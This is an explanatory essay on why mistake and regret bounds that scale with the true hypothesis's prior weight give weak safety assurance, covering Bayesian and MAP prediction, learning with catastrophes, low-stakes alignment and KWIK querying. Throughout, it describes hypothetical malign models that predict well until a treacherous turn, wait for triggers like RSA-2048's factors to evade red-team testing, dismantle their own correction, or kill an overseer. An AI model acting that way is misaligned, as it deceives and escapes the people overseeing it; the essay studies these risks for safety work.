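# Why mistake bounds that scale with the true hypothesis's prior weight give little safety assurance

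## What a mistake bound promises and how it depends on prior weight

A mistake bound is a proven upper limit on the total number of errors a learning algorithm will make. The algorithms learn online, which means they predict one item, see the correct answer, and adjust before the next, with no separate training phase. A Bayesian learner spreads its confidence, or weight, over many candidate hypotheses and shifts it as data come in. Its mistake bound depends on a single number, the weight it gave the true hypothesis before seeing any data.

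Researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what their designers intend, took up these bounds because they worried that a learner comparing candidate explanations may come to rely on one that predicts well for a long time and then predicts falsely when doing so causes harm. A theorem that caps the number of false predictions might also cap the harm. The alignment researchers Michael Cohen and Vanessa Kosoy and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter have designed algorithms based on this hope. Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger, also alignment researchers, have doubted that the bounds are small enough, or that the theorems describe the systems people train. Much of the disagreement is about the size of the true hypothesis's prior weight and how the proofs use it.

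### Hypotheses, weights and a small example

Suppose a program watches a shop clerk handle returns and tries to predict whether the clerk will accept or refuse each request. The clerk is the demonstrator, the human whose behaviour the learner imitates. A hypothesis is a complete rule for predicting the data, which here means a model of how the clerk decides. The learner considers eight hypotheses. In seven of them, the clerk accepts anything bought within a fixed number of days (10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70) and refuses anything older. The eighth, M, matches the 70-day rule except at the thousandth request, where it predicts that the clerk will accept a necklace bought a year earlier. The clerk in fact follows the 70-day rule.

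M is a malign hypothesis because it predicts correctly until a false prediction would serve some other end, in this case the interest of whoever brings back the necklace. Some writers prefer the word "treacherous". The forum post *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* applies "treacherous turn" to any learned system that performs well in training and then competently pursues unwanted goals after deployment, whether or not it intended to deceive. M is only a rule with an exception, but alignment researchers worry about much stranger malign hypotheses. The 2021 forum thread *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* includes the example of a model that simulates an alien civilisation, whose members work out that they are in a simulation and predict well until they see a chance to influence the world outside. The proofs below apply in the same way to M and to the alien model.

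The prior weight of a hypothesis, w, is the probability that the learner gives it before seeing any data. Here each of the eight hypotheses has a prior weight of 1/8. A hypothesis's posterior weight is its probability after some data. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior weight by the probability of the observed data under that hypothesis, then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Because these hypotheses are deterministic, a single false prediction reduces a hypothesis's weight to zero, and the remaining hypotheses share the total in proportion to their prior weights.

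The example uses equal weights for convenience, but an infinite list of hypotheses cannot have equal weights. The usual choice bases a hypothesis's weight on its description length, the number of bits needed to write it as a program. A hypothesis of K bits gets a weight of about 2^(−K). Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, offer this as one possible prior over models of a human demonstrator. They add that a different programming language would change the relative lengths, and that there are no clear criteria for choosing a language. Under such a prior, M would weigh somewhat less than the 70-day rule because M's exception takes extra bits to write. Whether real malign hypotheses are also longer than the correct one is contested.

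### Each error removes half of the surviving weight

The learner in the shop predicts by weighted majority vote. It adds up the weights of the surviving hypotheses that predict "accept", does the same for "refuse", and predicts whichever answer has the larger sum. It may break ties either way, and in this run it breaks every tie wrongly.

| Request | Item bought | Hypotheses for "accept" | Hypotheses for "refuse" | Learner predicts | Clerk decides | Weight surviving |
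|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 days ago | 50, 60, 70, M | 10, 20, 30, 40 | refuse | accept | 4/8 |
| 2 | 65 days ago | 70, M | 50, 60 | refuse | accept | 2/8 |
| 3 to 999 | various | 70 and M agree | 70 and M agree | correctly | as predicted | 2/8 |
| 1,000 | a year ago | M | 70 | accept | refuse | 1/8 |

The learner makes three errors, and no sequence of requests could have produced a fourth. The general argument is short. Let W be the total prior weight of the hypotheses that have made no false prediction so far. At the start W is at most 1. When the learner errs, the hypotheses behind its prediction held at least half of W, and every one of them falls, so W shrinks to half or less. After m errors W is therefore at most 2^(−m). But the correct hypothesis never falls, so W can never drop below w. Hence w ≤ 2^(−m), and rearranging gives

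m ≤ log2(1/w).

With eight equally weighted hypotheses, the bound is log2(8) = 3 mistakes. The correct hypothesis's posterior weight at least doubles each time the learner errs, and a weight of 1/8 can double only three times before it reaches 1.

In *Lecture 12* of a machine learning course, Blum and Sharma (2025) present the equal-weight case under its usual name, the halving algorithm. They also restate the general case: with weights set by description length, the learner makes at most one mistake per bit of the correct hypothesis. The bound looks strong because it is logarithmic. A learner can start with 2^1000 equally weighted hypotheses, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and make at most a thousand mistakes, however long it runs.

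The proof assumes nothing about where the data come from. Later requests need not resemble earlier ones, and an adversary who knows the learner's code may choose all of them. The proof does assume realizability, meaning that the correct hypothesis is among those the learner considers, because otherwise W could fall to zero.

A better algorithm can escape the dependence on w for some lists of hypotheses, but not in general. Blum and Sharma point out that the halving algorithm is not always optimal. But consider a rule that answers "yes" when an item has at least one of certain features, where the learner does not know which of n possible features count. There are 2^n such rules, so the halving algorithm errs at most n times. An adversary can present n items, each with a different single feature, and declare every prediction wrong. Some rule fits any such series of answers, so every deterministic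 learner can be made to err n times, which is exactly log2(1/w).

### Hypotheses that give probabilities

A real clerk's decisions vary with mood, so a hypothesis about a person has to give probabilities, such as 90 per cent for "accept" and 10 per cent for "refuse". A single observation may then not refute it. Counting errors also makes less sense, because even someone who knew the clerk's true probabilities would sometimes guess wrong. Instead, one can bound the distance between the learner's probabilities and the true ones.

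Ray Solomonoff, who founded the theory of universal induction, proved the central result in 1978. Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, state it for any countable list of hypotheses. The learner predicts with the Bayes mixture, written ξ, which is the average of all the hypotheses weighted by their posteriors. Write μ for the correct hypothesis, a for a possible next outcome and x for the data so far. Then

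the sum over all steps of the expected value of Σ_a (μ(a|x) − ξ(a|x))² is at most ln(1/w).

The derivation replaces the halving step with a single inequality. The mixture's probability for any string of data is a sum of terms, one per hypothesis, and one of those terms is w times the probability under μ. So the mixture's probability is at least w times the true one, however long the string, and the logarithm of the ratio of the true probability to the mixture's is at most ln(1/w). That logarithm is also a sum over steps, because the probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its successive symbols. Averaged over data that μ generates, each step contributes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and predicted probabilities, a measure of mismatch that is at least the sum of their squared differences. The expected squared differences, summed over all steps, therefore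 total at most ln(1/w).

*On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* shows that if the correct hypothesis is deterministic, the probabilities the mixture gives to wrong outcomes add up to at most ln(1/w) over the whole future. A learner that draws its answers at random from the mixture therefore makes at most ln(1/w) errors on average, which is about 2.1 in the shop example. When the weights are set by description length K, the limit is K ln 2, as *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) states it.

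Poland and Hutter convert squared errors into a count, which better shows how often a prediction is badly off. The expected number of steps on which a predicted probability misses the true one by more than ε is at most ln(1/w)/ε². For a prior weight w of 2^(−20), or about one in a million, ln(1/w) is about 13.9, so the expected number of steps with a miss of more than 0.1 is at most 1,386. This bound is finite but considerably looser than the one for deterministic hypotheses.

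### Predicting with only one hypothesis

Both results depend on the learner consulting all its hypotheses at every step, which practical systems rarely do. Maximum a posteriori (MAP) prediction uses only the hypothesis with the highest posterior weight. In terms of description length, it picks the hypothesis that minimises the bits needed to describe the hypothesis plus the bits needed to describe the data given that hypothesis. Poland and Hutter remark that fitting a single neural network, with a penalty to prevent overfitting, amounts to searching for such a hypothesis.

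The shop example already shows the difference. All eight hypotheses begin with the same weight, so the MAP learner can try them in any order. Suppose it starts with the 10-day rule, moves to the next rule whenever its current one is refuted, and reaches M before the correct rule. Customers bring items bought 15, 25, 35, 45, 55 and 65 days ago. Each item refutes only the rule the learner is using, so the learner errs six times. It then adopts M and errs a seventh time at the thousandth request, the necklace. On the same requests, a majority vote errs at most once, on the necklace, because until then the hypothesis about to be refuted is always in the minority.

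Poland and Hutter give the general form of this problem. There are N hypotheses, each with prior weight w = 1/N, and the true sequence is an endless run of ones. Each of the N − 1 wrong hypotheses predicts ones until a different step and zeros from then on, so exactly one is ruled out per step. If ties go against the truth, a MAP learner can follow each wrong hypothesis in turn and make N − 1 errors. The number of errors therefore grows in proportion to 1/w rather than log(1/w). Poland and Hutter also prove that the total squared error of MAP prediction is at most 21/w, so it never grows faster than in proportion to 1/w.

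When the true hypothesis has prior weight w = 2^(−20), a majority vote over all the hypotheses makes at most 20 errors on any data, while the MAP learner makes up to 1,048,575 on the run of ones. A learner that samples from the mixture would make about 13.4 errors on that run, by direct summation. Its bound is 13.9, so the logarithmic bound is nearly tight here too. Describing the true hypothesis with 20 more bits would add 20 errors to the majority vote's bound and multiply the MAP learner's by about a million.

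The wrong hypotheses in this construction fail exactly as malign ones would. Each predicts perfectly until a particular step and errs there, and no two share that step. Cohen cited the same case in the 2021 thread when he told Christiano that error bounds are logarithmic in the prior weight for full Bayesian prediction but only inverse for MAP prediction. He also thought the case a preposterous picture of ordinary learning. He argued that at least half of the hypotheses that outweigh the truth would already fail to predict a paragraph of real text, so even the MAP learner would at first eliminate wrong hypotheses half at a time. That seems right for hypotheses that are wrong in ordinary ways. It is less reassuring for a hypothesis selected to predict everything correctly until its chosen step, and Christiano replied that a theorem would have to cover the phase in which only such hypotheses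 remain.

Approximating the full mixture can bring the factor 1/w back into the error bound. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) consider a predictor whose total loss, on data drawn from the Bayes mixture, exceeds the mixture's by at most η bits over the entire sequence. This is the natural way to describe a neural network trained well but not perfectly. They prove that the predictor's total squared error in an environment of prior weight w is at most about 1.1 × (log2(1/w) + η/w). For w = 2^(−20) and η = 0.01 bits, the logarithmic term contributes about 22 to this bound and the approximation term about 11,500.

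Li and Teng prove that the approximation term is unavoidable by taking an opening stretch of data that is certain to occur in the actual environment but has a very small probability q under the mixture. They then replace the next η/q predictions after that opening with coin flips. Measured against the mixture, each replacement adds at most q bits of error, because the opening is so unlikely, and the total stays within η. In the actual environment, every one of the coin flips makes the predictions worse. Li and Teng also show that the excess error is only of order η on average over environments drawn from the prior, which explains how a trained predictor can look excellent on a broad benchmark. This average gives little assurance about a learner that imitates one particular person, because the only environment that matters is the one containing that person, and its prior weight may be tiny.

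### Why the bounds looked useful for safety

In "Online guarantees and AI control", Christiano explains the appeal of this kind of theorem. He asks for performance close to that of the best policy in some class, with no assumptions about the data. The usual guarantees in machine learning assume that the cases seen in use come from the same source as those seen in training. A malign hypothesis could exploit any difference between them by behaving well on everything that looks like training and badly afterwards. A bound that holds for every sequence of data leaves no such difference to exploit, because the learner never stops learning and every step counts towards the same total.

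Mistakes can also be bounded when no hypothesis is perfect. In the weighted majority algorithm, which Blum and Sharma also present, a false prediction halves a hypothesis's weight instead of eliminating the hypothesis. When the learner errs, hypotheses with at least half the total weight were wrong, so halving their weights cuts the total by at least a quarter. If the best of n equally weighted hypotheses errs m times, the same argument as before shows that the learner errs at most about 2.4 × (m + log2 n) times, again whatever the data. Bounds that compare a learner with the best member of a class in hindsight are called regret bounds.

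A malign hypothesis loses weight with every error. If the hypotheses are deterministic, M is eliminated after one false prediction. If they give probabilities, the loss is gradual but just as certain. For example, if a malign hypothesis gives 10 per cent to something the clerk then does, and the correct hypothesis gives it 90 per cent, the malign one loses a factor of nine relative to the correct one in a single step. It can shade its probabilities only slightly, but then it distorts the predictions only slightly. This is also true of the aliens in the forum thread, who may be far cleverer than the learner and may know exactly how it updates. The proof doesn't depend on how a hypothesis produces its predictions, so cleverness doesn't let them avoid the loss.

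This property is unusual for a safety argument, because most attempts to detect a deceptive model depend on the model being unable to recognize the test. In the thread, Cohen says his approach uses error bounds to avoid malign predictions, and he notes that neural networks lack such bounds.

### What the total leaves open

A mistake bound limits how many errors a learner can make but not when it makes them. In the shop, the learner made 997 correct predictions in a row between its second and third errors, and this did not make the third less likely. In the proof, weight disappears only when a surviving hypothesis predicts falsely, and the 70-day rule and M agreed throughout the run. At any time the number of errors still possible is at most log2(W/w), where W is the surviving weight, and predictions on which all survivors agree leave W unchanged. If M's exception had come at the millionth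 request, the learner would have had a longer record of success, but the bound on its remaining errors would have been the same.

The probabilistic bound also doesn't limit when errors occur. Poland and Hutter caution that the squared errors need not shrink steadily, so their finite sum doesn't imply that the error at step t falls faster than 1/t. For one family of MAP predictions about coin flips, *On the Convergence Speed of MDL Predictions for Bernoulli Sequences* shows that most of the total loss comes very late. Each of these late losses is small, which makes the delay tolerable. But an error from a deterministic hypothesis like M is as large at step 1,000 as it would have been at step 1.

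The bound also counts all errors equally, however much harm they do. The first two errors in the shop were wrong guesses about purchases a few weeks old, and the third concerned a necklace. If the program had been handling returns in place of the clerk, the first two would have annoyed customers and the third would have handed money to a thief, yet the theorem counts each as one error. If a malign hypothesis makes only one false prediction, we should expect it to come when it would do the most harm, and a single error can be enough to cause a catastrophe.

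The bound rules out all mistakes only when log2(1/w) is less than 1, that is, when w exceeds 1/2. The correct hypothesis then outweighs all its rivals combined and wins every vote, so the learner predicts correctly even before it has seen any data. At exactly 1/2, a tie can still lead to a mistake. Under a prior of 2^(−K), w exceeds 1/2 only if the correct description of the clerk is less than one bit long.

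## Why one catastrophic error is enough to defeat a small error count

A limit on errors is a limit on harm only when the cost of a single error is also limited. If no error costs more than L, a majority-vote learner whose correct hypothesis has prior weight w loses at most

L × log2(1/w)

over its whole life. If the dearest item in the shop costs $40, the three errors that the learner can make there cost at most $120. If the shop also sells a $50,000 necklace, the guarantee rises to $150,000, which may be more than the shop is worth. A better prior would not help much. Even a proof that the learner errs only once would permit the loss of one necklace.

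Averaging makes a catastrophic error harder to see. Regret bounds are often stated as a loss per step. After T requests, the average loss is at most L × log2(1/w)/T, which falls towards zero as T grows, however large L is. A $150,000 loss spread over a million requests averages 15 cents a request.

The average keeps falling even after an irreversible disaster. At each step, the proof compares the learner's prediction with the correct one given everything that has happened so far, including the results of the learner's own errors. Suppose the third error bankrupts the shop. From then on the correct response is to do nothing, and the learner predicts this perfectly. The count stays at three, although the owner loses income every day the shop is shut.

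Cohen and colleagues start from the problem that one mistake during learning can change everything that happens afterwards. In the abstract posted with *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, they criticise earlier work on imitation for assuming environments that restart, which limits how much any mistake can matter.

### Malign errors come at the worst moments

If errors fell at random, a small error count would still give considerable assurance. Three errors scattered over a thousand requests, only one of which involves a necklace, would have a 0.3 per cent chance of including that request. But M always errs on the necklace request, and the bound is the same in both cases.

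Several malign hypotheses may also err at the same moment without communicating. Cohen argued in the thread that some moments are better for treachery than others, so a fair number of malign models should err at similar times. He saw this as an advantage for a learner that can stop and ask a human, since one question would expose many of them. But it endangers a learner that has to act on its own prediction, because hypotheses that err together can outvote the correct one.

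Cohen also pointed out that models with different goals must make different false predictions to have different effects, which might split their votes. A commenter in the thread described a case in which the votes don't split at first. He imagined ten billion equally weighted models of a human demonstrator, one of them correct and each of the others pursuing a different goal. The demonstrator keeps a hammer ready to smash the machine if it misbehaves, so every malign model recommends exactly what the demonstrator would do until he is distracted. Then they all recommend killing him, because that is a useful first step towards almost any of their goals. Their recommendations diverge only afterwards.

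If the imitator consults only 10,000 of these models, the correct one has a one-in-a-million chance of being among them, and the demonstrator dies. Cohen replied that his algorithm can consult enough models to make it very likely that the correct one stays in the set, in which case the imitator asks the demonstrator instead of killing him. The commenter also worked out what happens mathematically after the death. A dead demonstrator takes no action when asked, so the imitator discards every model that predicts anything else. It then matches the demonstrator perfectly, as if the correct model had always been of a person who intended to be killed.

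### When the correct hypothesis outweighs its malign rivals

A learner can still be safe from malign errors if the correct hypothesis is heavy enough compared with the malign ones. In the thread, Kosoy writes ε for an upper limit on the total prior weight of the malign hypotheses and δ for a lower limit on the prior weight of the correct one. Suppose that the data have already refuted every ordinary wrong hypothesis. The surviving weight W is then at most ε + w, where w is the weight of the correct hypothesis and is at least δ. The limit on the errors still to come, log2(W/w), is therefore at most

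log2((ε + w)/w) = log2(1 + ε/w) ≤ log2(1 + ε/δ).

This is less than 1 exactly when ε is less than δ. Since the number of errors is a whole number, it must then be zero.

In the table, δ is the correct hypothesis's exact weight. The last column applies to a learner that draws its answer at random in proportion to the weights, at a step where all the malign hypotheses err together.

| ε/δ | log2(1 + ε/δ) | Most errors by majority vote | Chance of error when sampling |
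|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.58 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1.58 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 2^100 | just over 100 | 100 | almost 1 |

The zero in the first row depends on the majority vote. A learner that samples instead still has a one in three chance of making the fatal error. It would need a ratio of about one in a million to reduce that chance to one in a million.

If the malign hypotheses together weigh 2^100 times as much as the correct one, they could cause a hundred errors, but only if they err in groups that each weigh at least as much as the correct hypothesis and all the malign groups still to err. Each additional error therefore doubles the malign weight required. If they all err together instead, the learner makes one error and then discards them all, but the low error count gives little assurance if that error is catastrophic. A million malign hypotheses that are each slightly lighter than the correct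 one cause no errors at all if each errs at a different step, because the other hypotheses outvote it.

The weight that matters is therefore the combined weight of the hypotheses that err at the same time. Someone who doesn't know when the malign hypotheses will act has to assume they will all act at once, and so needs ε to be less than δ.

This condition is much easier to meet than the one for avoiding all errors from the start, which requires w to exceed 1/2. For example, suppose the correct hypothesis has a prior weight of 2^(−1000) and the malign ones together have half that. The learner may make up to a thousand errors over its life, but none after the ordinary hypotheses have been ruled out. The actual ratio of malign to correct weight may be much higher, and Christiano gives significant probability to 2^100 or more.

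Malign hypotheses can also do harm in the earlier phase, while ordinary wrong hypotheses survive, by tipping a close vote between the ordinary ones. Kosoy's set-up assumes that a predictor with no malign hypotheses is safe, so that ordinary errors are tolerable. She conceded that a related assumption was a kind of cheating, because a sequence of actions can be dangerous even when each action comes from a different harmless hypothesis.

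### Learning with catastrophes

In 2016 Christiano proposed a way to state the learning problem that treats catastrophes separately from average performance. He defined a catastrophe as an event that people are unwilling to accept even once, such as a self-driving car speeding up to 65 mph on a residential street and hitting a pedestrian. In his model of learning with catastrophes, an agent acts in a series of episodes. Each episode produces a transcript of what the agent observed and did, and a reward between 0 and 1. During training, the designers have an oracle that can judge whether any given transcript is catastrophic. For a weak system, the oracle might be a quality-control analyst.

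The oracle should condemn a transcript only if the agent made a disastrous decision in a situation that a good agent should be able to handle. It can judge invented transcripts as well as real ones, so training can begin before the agent has acted in the world. But the agent can't consult it while acting, because there is no time to wait for an analyst.

Christiano judges an algorithm by the probability that it ever causes a catastrophe and by the total reward it earns if it doesn't. One catastrophe in real use means failure, whatever the reward. The target is to earn as much as the best policy, within some class, that never makes a catastrophic decision. In the online version, the agent learns as it goes and every real episode counts. In the batch version, it first trains on many episodes in which catastrophes carry no penalty, and only its reward and probability of catastrophe in later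 use count.

All this assumes that some policy avoids catastrophe in every possible environment, which one commenter considered a strong assumption. If the oracle judges only outcomes, then for any outcome it deems catastrophic, some possible environment produces that outcome whatever the agent does. The oracle therefore also has to judge the agent's actions and consider whether the agent could have known they would do harm.

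With unlimited use of the oracle, Christiano could turn any competent online learner into a safe one. Before each real episode, the designers run the learner in every possible environment. If any run ends in a catastrophe, they add the transcript to the learner's training data with a reward of −1 and repeat the search. The search must eventually find no catastrophes, because a competent learner needs only a limited number of corrections.

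A mistake bound is more useful for imaginary episodes than for real use, because imaginary errors do no harm. If the correct hypothesis has a prior weight of 2^(−1000), and each imagined catastrophe shows the learner what the right answer would have been, a majority-vote learner needs at most a thousand corrections. But the search for these errors is very large, since an episode with just 100 yes-or-no observations can unfold in 2^100 ways, or about 10^30.

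Christiano's practical substitute is a red team, a second system trained to act as the environment and provoke a catastrophe. Before each real episode, the two systems play a series of games. If a game ends in catastrophe, its transcript goes into the agent's training data with a reward of −1 and into the adversary's with a reward of +1, and the series restarts. If the game ends safely, the adversary receives −1. The agent moves on to the real episode only after the adversary has failed N times in a row.

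Christiano thought this approach had serious problems and couldn't work on its own. It relies on an adversary so good that if the adversary can't provoke a catastrophe, the real world can't either. Hubinger objects in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* that a malign model may wait for something no adversary can produce. His example is RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is extremely hard to factor. A model that misbehaves only when it sees the factors would get through every game, because the adversary doesn't know them, but it would misbehave if they appeared in the news years later.

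Kosoy answered that if failures are random, testing doesn't need to find such rare cases. Running a system in n trial environments, each for as long as its intended use, reduces the probability of failure to about 1/n. She proposed training entirely in synthetic environments, drawn from the same prior as the real one, so that the system couldn't tell training from use. Hubinger agreed that random failures might be manageable. But he expected any competitive system to need access to internet text, from which it could work out the date, how closely people were watching it, and whether other models had already defected.

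Christiano has also considered making the adversary's job easier by letting it describe a situation in which the agent would misbehave, rather than construct one. "The factors of RSA-2048 appear" would then be enough. He has some hope for this because a malign failure has to use the model's intelligence, and gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, develops intelligence only in parts of the model that do something during training. The parts that would produce the failure must therefore already be active while the testers can examine them.

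A human oracle might also mistake a powerful system's catastrophic action for a harmless one. Christiano concluded that the oracle would have to be a team of humans and AI systems more competent than the system in training, and nobody has such an oracle to begin with.

### Many small decisions can fail together

Christiano again distinguished ordinary errors from fatal ones in a public discussion of his research agenda. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another alignment researcher, had argued that a network trained on labelled examples would go wrong on certain odd inputs that look typical to it. Christiano did not think this was the main danger. If the inputs change and the network does badly, its designers can retrain it on the new inputs, repeating this until it does well. In his view, all the evidence so far was consistent with gradient descent in effect achieving an online regret bound, even though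 nobody could prove one for neural networks.

Christiano thought the harder problem was a small number of errors that matter too much. He described a model that fails in new circumstances by dismantling whatever was supposed to correct it. Such an error also undermines the guarantee about later errors, because a mistake bound assumes that the learner receives the correct answer after each mistake. Without those corrections, the learner can repeat the same mistake forever.

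Another participant pressed Christiano on errors left over from training, since a mistake bound allows them to occur at any time after people start to rely on the learner. Christiano accepted this and considered it hopeless to use up the remaining errors during training, since that would mean finding every mistake the model could make.

He hoped instead for models that never make an irrecoverable mistake. Such a model could stay very far from anything irreversible, even if that made it more cautious than necessary. This would work if keeping that distance is not much harder than doing the task, and if training can distinguish models that keep it from models that don't.

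A critic replied that the plan conflicts with using AI for anything large, such as preventing nuclear war. The designers can divide a large task into many small decisions and have several copies of the model vote on each. This protects against a few bad decisions if the errors are independent. If five copies are each wrong one time in a hundred, independently, their majority is wrong only about once in 100,000. But if the copies all go wrong in the same situations, the majority is wrong one time in a hundred. The critic thought a bad model was more likely to produce correlated errors.

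The critic seems right about this, and malign hypotheses strengthen the point. Five copies of a learner with the same weights give the same answer to the same question, so a hypothesis that controls one vote controls all five. Christiano conceded that he had spoken carelessly and that nobody can separate the risk of catastrophe from the rest of the task.

The critic also objected that adding up scores for separate decisions, and subtracting a penalty for the worst one, misses cases where the value of a decision depends on the others. For example, one wrong character can crash a program, but a second does little more damage. Christiano answered that he had meant catastrophe avoidance only to stop individual decisions from becoming so important that average performance no longer means much. The people overseeing the system would have to account for the dependence between decisions by judging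 how much each one adds, given the others.

### Where the bounds are enough

In *low stakes alignment*, Christiano isolates the part of the problem for which regret bounds are enough. A situation is low-stakes if no handful of decisions matters much, so people care only about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. A situation is not low-stakes if an AI system could quickly corrupt its own training or seize resources from humans. In a high-stakes situation, a few decisions can do irreversible harm before anyone can retrain the system.

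In his formal definition, U_t(y) is the expected utility if the system gives output y at step t and then behaves as intended at every later step. The largest difference in U_t between any two outputs is ρ, and k is the number of steps that pass before the designers can train on the result of a decision. The goal is to come within O(ρk√T) of the total utility that an aligned model would achieve over T decisions.

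If the worst decision costs $1 and retraining is immediate, the loss over a million decisions is on the order of $1,000, or a tenth of a cent per decision. Because U_t includes all later consequences, a disaster stays in the sum, unlike in the example of the bankrupt shop, and makes ρ so large that the bound permits the loss of everything.

Suppose a majority-vote learner keeps its weights fixed all day and updates them each night. If it made any errors that day, the update removes at least half of the remaining weight, so errors can occur on at most log2(1/w) days, where w is the true hypothesis's prior weight. But the learner may get all k decisions wrong on each of those days, so with a loss of ρ per error, the total loss can reach ρ × k × log2(1/w). With a prior weight of 2^(−1000) and 10,000 decisions a day, the bound allows ten million errors. At a cent each, they would cost $100,000,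 which a large business might accept in exchange for a guarantee that holds on any data.

A shopkeeper could create such a setting on purpose. The program might handle only refunds of up to $40, send larger ones to a manager, and learn from the day's decisions each evening. This works because the shopkeeper can tell in advance which requests are dangerous. Such a setting is much harder to arrange for a system whose most harmful action may look like an ordinary email or a routine code change.

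Christiano acknowledges that the low-stakes argument makes two assumptions. The first is that gradient descent optimises well enough. It has a proven √T bound only for convex losses, where any downhill path leads to the best solution, and the losses of neural networks are not convex. He expects something similar to hold anyway, because poor optimisation would hold back aligned and unaligned models alike, but he says he would change his mind if experiments showed otherwise. The second is that the designers judge decisions correctly, since a learner can have an excellent regret bound while learning from the wrong feedback. Christiano warns that even if every large change takes thousands of small steps, things could go badly wrong through steps that humans don't understand.

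Average performance can also be enough in a high-stakes setting if the learner tests another system instead of acting itself. In the discussion of his agenda, Christiano imagined a learner that searches for inputs on which a model would behave malignly. If it fails at a tenth of its searches, the designers lose a tenth of their tests, which is much less serious than a model causing a catastrophe a tenth of the time. They can also repeat a search. If the learner has at most a thousand errors left, at least one of 1,001 attempts must succeed.

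That guarantee requires the learner to find out when a search has failed, since otherwise it could miss the same flaw every time. Christiano proposes that a more capable overseer score a random sample of the learner's answers. Scoring a fraction x of them multiplies the expected limit on errors by 1/x, so if the overseer scores one answer in a hundred, a limit of 1,000 errors becomes 100,000.

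## Asking a human instead of risking an error: how many questions it takes

A learner that can ask a human can avoid risking errors by acting only when every hypothesis that still fits the data predicts the same thing. Otherwise it makes a query, letting the human decide and learning from what the human does. If the correct hypothesis is on its list, the learner never acts wrongly, because any unanimous prediction includes the correct one. Queries take the human's time, though, and there may be many more of them than the errors a majority vote would have made.

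Suppose the program can now pass any request to the clerk to decide, and it sees the clerk's decision only when it asks. Customers bring items bought 15, 25, 35, 45, 55 and 65 days ago, followed by the necklace. On the first request, the 10-day rule predicts "refuse" and the other seven hypotheses predict "accept", so the program asks. The clerk accepts, which eliminates only the 10-day rule. Each of the next five requests eliminates one more rule, and the necklace eliminates M. The program has made seven queries and no errors. A majority vote would have made no queries and at most one error, which would have been on the $50,000 necklace.

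### Knows What It Knows

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) formally defined this kind of learning and abbreviated it as KWIK. An adversary picks the true rule from a list known to the learner and chooses inputs one at a time. For each input, the learner either answers or says "I don't know", and it sees the true answer only when it says "I don't know". A single answer that misses the truth by more than a set tolerance makes the run a failure, and the probability of failure must stay below a set limit. The aim is to say "I don't know" as rarely as possible.

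For N deterministic hypotheses, Li and colleagues prove that the unanimity rule needs at most N − 1 queries. The rule queries the human only when the remaining hypotheses make different predictions, so each answer refutes at least one of them. The correct hypothesis is never refuted, and the queries stop once it is the only one left. If the hypotheses have equal prior weights, w is 1/N and the limit is 1/w − 1. A similar limit holds for unequal weights if the designers know a lower limit on w and discard every hypothesis with a smaller weight, because at most 1/w hypotheses can have weight w or more.

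An error by a majority vote removes at least half the surviving weight, but a query may remove only one hypothesis, so the limit rises from log2(1/w) errors to about 1/w queries. In the other direction, a learner can always guess instead of asking, and will then make no more errors than it would have made queries.

Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum (2010), in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, give an example in which the gap between errors and questions is as wide as it can be. Adapted to a shop, suppose exactly one of 2^20 possible gift-card codes is fraudulent, and each hypothesis names a different one. A learner that may err treats every code as genuine until it is wrong, and makes only one error. A learner that may not err has to ask about each new code until the fraudulent one appears, which can take 1,048,575 questions.

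The clerk's time limits are another such case. If the limit could be any number of days from 1 to 1,000, an adversary can always find an item on which just one surviving rule disagrees with the rest, and so can force 999 queries. A majority vote would make at most nine errors.

Some lists of hypotheses require far fewer questions. Li and colleagues show that three queries are enough when each hypothesis is a possible position of an unknown point on a map and the learner has to predict the distance from that point to other places, even though there are infinitely many hypotheses. Each answer places the unknown point on a circle, and three circles whose centres don't lie on one line meet in at most one point. We shouldn't expect hypotheses about a person's behaviour to be this easy to narrow down, and a malign hypothesis can agree with the correct one on every input except one.

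### Buying fewer questions with a few errors

A learner can make fewer queries if it is allowed some errors. Sayedi and colleagues show that a learner allowed k errors needs at most (k + 1) × N^(1/(k+1)) queries.

With one permitted error, the learner acts on the majority's prediction when fewer than √N hypotheses dissent, and otherwise asks. Each query removes at least √N hypotheses, so the learner makes at most √N queries before its first error. After the error, only the dissenting minority of fewer than √N hypotheses remains, and the unanimity rule needs at most √N more queries, for a total of at most 2√N. Sayedi and colleagues compare this to a puzzle in which someone has two eggs and must find the highest floor of a building from which an egg survives the fall. They can test widely spaced floors with the first egg, but once it breaks, they must test the remaining floors one at a time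 with the second.

For N = 2^20 the limits are as follows.

| Errors allowed | Most queries |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,048,575 |
| 1 | 2,048 |
| 3 | 128 |
| 4 | 80 |
| 9 | 40 |
| 20 | 0 |

Permitting the first error cuts the number of queries by a factor of about 500. This works very well if errors are merely annoying, but badly against malign hypotheses, because the learner asks fewer questions by ignoring small minorities. If nearly all the remaining hypotheses are malign and they err together, the correct hypothesis is the minority being ignored, and the learner acts on the fatal prediction without asking.

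### The alignment version of the problem

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) sets out a research agenda for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI alignment organisation. The first item is "inductive ambiguity identification", the problem of building a system that notices when its training data don't settle a case, and asks only then. The paper illustrates this with an old parable about a neural network that the US army built to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The network did suspiciously well, but it had learned to recognise the weather, because every Soviet tank in the pictures stood in sunshine and every American tank under cloud. A system that kept both hypotheses, tank type and brightness, would ask a human when it first saw an American tank on a sunny day.

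Taylor and colleagues wanted guarantees that, after some period, a system makes no significant mistakes. They rejected methods that are right 95 per cent of the time, since a single error could be too much. KWIK learning came closest to what they wanted, but they knew of efficient algorithms only for simple lists of hypotheses, such as small finite ones. They also objected to its assumption that the correct hypothesis is on the list. One existing variant partly relaxed that assumption, but the number of questions could then grow exponentially with the number of features, even for linear rules.

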